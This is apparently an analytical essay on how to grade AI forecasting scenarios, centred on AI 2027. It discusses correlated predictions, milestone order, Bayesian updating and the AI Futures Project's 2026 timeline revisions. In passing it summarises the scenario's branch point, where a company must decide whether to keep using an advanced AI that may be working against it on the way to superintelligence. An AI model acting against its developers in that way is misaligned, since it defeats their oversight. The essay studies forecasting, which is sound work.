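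This prediction is unusually informative because well-informed people disagreed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that found open models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close. The two-year scorecard put the best open models, which are Chinese, three to six months behind. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), however, David Sacks, a former White House adviser, puts the American lead over China at six to nine months, and others doubt that benchmark scores show Chinese companies can compete. None of these figures suggests that open models fell far behind.

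Aschenbrenner correctly expected computing power to be concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Aschenbrenner's forecast more likely failed because he assumed the leaders' methods would stay out of reach. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek developed important techniques of their own, and American companies accuse some Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

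The scorecard argues that distillation makes the miss worse, because a lead that rivals can copy cheaply is not a lasting advantage. This is a convincing reply to Aschenbrenner's national security argument. Still, copying would keep the followers behind the leaders, while independent discoveries could put them ahead, so the two explanations suggest different futures.

One reader objected that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed in the advantage of closed ones. The scorecard's author accepted the narrower claim that the very best models would remain closed. The author had also said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations running would change the verdict. Setting such a condition is good practice, but this one is hard to meet, since the gap on some tasks was only a little longer than 18 months when Aschenbrenner made his prediction.

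A gap measured in months can also stay the same while the difference in capability changes. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, a model six months behind is behind by a factor of 3.2. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold each year, the same six months is a factor of ten. A grader who cares about what the models can do should measure the difference in capability as well as the delay.

### How many claims does one scenario test?

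The eight graded predictions rest on about five structural claims:

- Capabilities follow from effective compute.
- Investors will keep paying for more of it.
- Secrecy will preserve the leaders' advantage.
- Governments will take control of the most advanced projects.
- Automated research will cause an intelligence explosion.

Only the first three have had a real test. Two have held up so far, but secrecy has not. The audit's separate measures of investment, chips and electricity add little independent evidence, because money buys chips and chips use electricity. If one is on schedule, the others probably are too.

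Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* results have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their average is about as informative as that of this many independent results:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between each pair of predictions is 0.5, eight predictions are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Fifteen, the number that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded for 2025, are worth about 1.9, and no number is worth more than two. These figures are only illustrations, because the real correlations are unknown and would vary from pair to pair. But a single scenario probably tests only two to five independent structural claims, even if it contains fifty predictions. With so few claims, one failure is a large part of the record, and two successes don't establish that the writer understands how AI develops.

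### When a correct order counts as evidence

Some milestones can only arrive in one order. The four central milestones in *AI 2027* run from a superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence, and each includes the abilities of the one before it. An AI that does all AI research better than people must also be able to do the coding, so the four milestones could arrive together but never in reverse. Once they have all arrived on different dates, Kendall's tau will be a perfect 1, but *AI 2027* should get no credit for that score.

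Almost everyone expects some other sequences, even though they are not guaranteed by definition. Suppose a scenario implies a 90% chance that one milestone will come before another, and the milestones arrive in that order. If a rival account also gave that order 90%, the result doesn't help choose between the two. If the rival gave it 30%, the result favours the scenario by three to one.

The same arithmetic applies when scenarios get the order wrong. If two scenarios both gave a 15% chance that AI would prove a famous conjecture before it automated coding, the Riemann proof counts equally against both. It favours an account only if that account gave this order a higher probability and was written down before the proof.

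## What does a wrong order change about the rest of the scenario?

People grade a scenario partly to decide what to expect from the part that hasn't happened yet. If milestones arrive late but in the forecast order, a grader can move the remaining dates, whereas if they arrive in the wrong order, there may no longer be any reason to expect some of the later events at all.

### Stretching the calendar

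Lifland and Kokotajlo write a detailed trajectory, wait, and then check whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely. They make the rest of the trajectory faster or slower to match if events are on track.

In *AI 2027*, the takeoff (the passage from full coding automation to superintelligence) takes up the whole of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65, the pace measured in February 2026, gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029 and lasts more than 18 months instead of 12.

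They then made a second adjustment because they expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. They set their newer forecasting model to produce the stretched dates, added the slowdown, and got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The model leaves out any help AI could give with hardware design, which would shorten the takeoff.

Stretching the timeline slows every remaining step by the same factor. That is doubtful for a takeoff, whose speed depends mostly on what AI can do by then, not on how fast companies were moving in 2025. If full coding automation comes 11 months late but AI then speeds up research as much as it does in the scenario, the takeoff still lasts a year and ends in late 2028.

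Stretching the timeline also can't correct the order. The invented forecaster expected a famous conjecture to be settled after 36 months, but it was settled in less than 23, about 1.6 times as fast as forecast. At that pace, the automated coder should have arrived in April 2026, but it still hasn't.

Scorers can use the third of the four steps to check whether a wrong order means that events are leading to a different outcome from the scenario's, but the method has no rule for how much disorder is enough to conclude that.

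### Keeping the model runs that match

A forecaster with a computer model can instead simulate many possible histories, discard those that conflict with new evidence, and look at what happens next in the rest. The AI Futures Project's model produces such histories, each with its own values for uncertain quantities. If the histories differ in the order of events as well as the pace, the remaining ones can follow a different sequence from the original forecast.

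In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept the runs in which AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, their reading of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They wanted a new date for a superhuman AI researcher, which they now define roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations:

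| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per unit of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

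Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model's date moved later, because the speed-up was growing faster than that in most of the runs that passed the first test.

Even the most aggressive August forecast leaves fewer than 4% of runs, so the answer depends on whatever those unusual runs have in common. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That level of research taste came from the forecasting model, and nobody had measured it at Anthropic.

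A strict filter also treats the evidence as exact. Suppose 40 of 1,000 runs have a speed-up near 1.7 and the other 960 have a much smaller one. An assessment would report 1.7 in half of the fast runs and, by mistake, in 5% of the slow ones. Then 20 fast runs and 48 slow ones would match the report, so only 29% of the matching runs would be fast. If the mistake rate were 1%, that share would be 68%. These error rates are invented, but METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. It would be safer to weight each run by how well it fits the evidence than to keep some runs and discard the rest.

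The result also depends on which evidence the forecaster uses. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares *AI 2027* with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability inside those companies. The scenario's figures are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Part of this gap arises because the scenario forecast performance on METR's tidy test tasks, not messy office work. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted, which is harder to explain by the difference in tasks. Filtering on this evidence would favour slow runs. If no run could reproduce both the short tasks and the 1.7, the problem would be in the model's structure rather than the choice of runs.

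Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model's predictions had been so far off. They tested new parameter values and changes to the model itself but reached no firm conclusion. They did infer that each extra unit of capability must recently have been multiplying the speed-up by more than before. Another obvious possible cause is the team's earlier decision to lower its estimate of how much AI would help with research before fully automating coding. That change was a large part of why *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the model, put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. METR's assessment covers exactly this period before full automation, and suggests that AI was giving a lot of help.

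### A year of revisions

The team revised its forecasts three times in 2026. These were its median dates for an automated coder before the November update:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave two kinds of reasons for expecting an automated coder sooner. First, Kokotajlo now thought that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, which shortens the whole wait by 27%. Second, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he thought AI would need to complete one-year tasks, not three-year tasks, to count as an automated coder. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change brings the date forward another six months.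 A grader who saw only the new date couldn't tell how much of the change came from faster progress and how much from a lower requirement.

In August the team added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the speed-up minus one, which is the part due to AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the level for an automated coder at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. The part due to AI would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the team derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027.

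The team also again recalculated the scenario's dates at a slower pace. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo gave this very little weight, so it moved his model's date only one month earlier. He was encouraged that his other three methods, based on task length, programmers' speed-up and revenue, gave nearly the same answer. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person had guessed the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

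The November revision was the largest. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, everyone who wrote the update thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, a big revision may be due as much to forecasters updating late as to AI progressing quickly.

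New evidence should change the width of a forecast as well as its centre. Lifland's 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which a single stretched date would not show. Before most of the year's data came in, a member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of evidence should reduce uncertainty on average, but that signs of slow progress might increase it by spreading the probability over more distant years.

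Since August, the team's forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies or governments do, a missed date won't count against the team, so a grader will first have to decide whether that happened.

### Why did the forecaster expect that order?

Suppose a scenario puts milestone A before milestone B, but B comes first. If that order was based on the claim that B needs A, the reversal refutes the claim, and every later event that relied on it needs a new argument.

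But A and B may both depend on a shared cause, such as computing power, with A merely expected a little sooner. The reversal may then be chance, and the early arrival of B can be a reason to expect A sooner. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one:

| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| AI proves a famous conjecture by the end of 2026 | 40% | 10% |
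| Automated coder by the end of 2027 | 80% | 30% |

Before the proof arrives, the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027 is 55%. The proof raises the chance that AI is on the fast path to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The chance of the coder then rises to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%, or 70%, even though the proof arrived out of order.

The opposite can happen if both milestones need the same researchers and chips. B may have come early because companies neglected A, in which case A will probably be later than forecast.

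In *AI 2027*, AI first surpasses people at coding and only later at research as a whole. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the team's forecasters, considered preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 had matched expert humans in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. He took them as evidence that human-level coding was closer too, rather than as a sign that the sequence was wrong. That is reasonable if general improvements produced both skills, but less so if developers had trained specifically for taste.

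### Tracing the links in *AI 2027*

The November update implies a possible reversal that it doesn't discuss. If AI's speed-up of progress was five months ahead of the scenario, it had reached the scenario's April 2027 level in November 2026. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives a month before that level, in March 2027. In reality there is no such coder yet, so the speed-up would have come first. The five-month estimate is uncertain, and a lead of less than four months would remove the reversal.

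Even if the reversal is real, it refutes only the idea that a speed-up this large requires a superhuman coder first. It doesn't refute the claim that automating coding speeds up research, because AI already helps with research before March 2027 in the story. The table covers this link and some others through the story's last year.

| Later event in *AI 2027* | Date | What it rests on | Has the link failed? |
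|---|---|---|---|
| China steals the leading company's model | February 2027 | China's awakening to AI, and weak security | First part not seen by August |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Coding agents that speed up research | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | A superhuman coder that speeds up research further | Partly |
| One company's decision determines the ending | Autumn 2027 | A lead of three to nine months over its rivals | Yes |
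| Superintelligence | December 2027 | AI researchers that improve their successors | Not tested |

The weakened link in the third row makes the later event more likely to come early. That event still can't come before the superhuman coder, but the five-month gap between them already allows for some help from AI, and it could be shorter if AI helps more than the scenario assumes.

The theft depends on the AI companies' security as well as on China's awakening, so it could still happen without the awakening. In August the team doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as the story's company, because they weren't yet safe from AI agents, and weaker security makes a theft easier. A grader should therefore keep the theft as a possibility but drop the national project that carries it out in the story.

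The fourth row is more serious. The story splits when OpenBrain, under government oversight, decides whether to keep using an advanced AI that may be working against it. That decision matters so much because OpenBrain's American rivals are months behind. The real lead is two months at most, so a company that stopped today could be overtaken within weeks. A slowdown would need several companies to agree or a government to impose it. The scenario therefore needs a different ending, because moving the current one to 2028 or 2029 wouldn't make it more plausible.

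### How far should confidence in the theory fall?

When an order was likely but not certain, a reversal should reduce confidence in the theory behind it without destroying it. Three milestones can arrive in six orders. Suppose a theory gives its favourite order an 80% chance and each of the other five 4%, while a rival theory gives all six the same chance, 1/6. A grader starts out thinking the two theories equally likely to be right. Then one of the other five orders happens. The grader's new confidence in the first theory is:

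(0.5 × 0.04) ÷ (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.167) = 0.19

A grader's confidence falls from 50% to about 19% when the favourite order fails to happen. It would have risen to 83% if that order had happened. A grader who had good reasons to start at 90% would still be at 68% after the failure.

The forecast for later events should change with the grader's confidence in each theory. Suppose the first theory implies an 80% chance of an intelligence explosion by some date and its rival implies 30%. If the wrong order lowers the grader's confidence in the first theory from 50% to 20%, with the rest going to the rival, the overall chance falls from 55% to 40%. It shouldn't fall to 30%, because the first theory may still be right, but a grader who keeps using 80% ignores the failed prediction.

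Few real theories would treat all five wrong orders alike. Someone who is sure which milestone comes first but unsure about the order of the other two might give 12% to a swap of the last two and 2% to each of the other four wrong orders. Confidence in the theory would fall to 42% after the swap, but to 11% after a complete reversal.

### Early successes on easy milestones

Forecasters can also revise their forecasts too much when milestones arrive early. In August, Cotra found that AI was reaching her ten tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't think she should "mechanically increase" her probabilities for much more extreme events, such as parity, the point at which a leading AI company would do better to lose all its human technical staff than its AI agents. One reason was the bias towards easily specified tasks. Another was that people whose judgement she respected had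 warned her that the January forecasts were probably too bullish.

Mechanically dividing a five-year wait by 1.4 would have brought a milestone forward by 17 months. That is a large correction, and the evidence for it includes a video game and a visual novel.

Cotra was much more alarmed in November, after METR's assessment. She pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is consistent with her earlier caution, because faster AI research, unlike finishing *Pokémon*, is a step toward the extreme milestones. But Mowshowitz warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change the dates such an extrapolation gives.

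The implications of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are less clear. AI research needs original ideas, and the proof is good evidence that AI can have them. But most AI research results are harder to check than a proof. The invented forecaster should now expect other discoveries with checkable answers much sooner, and an automated coder perhaps somewhat sooner. The proof gives little reason to change the date for the first wedding that AI plans from start to finish.
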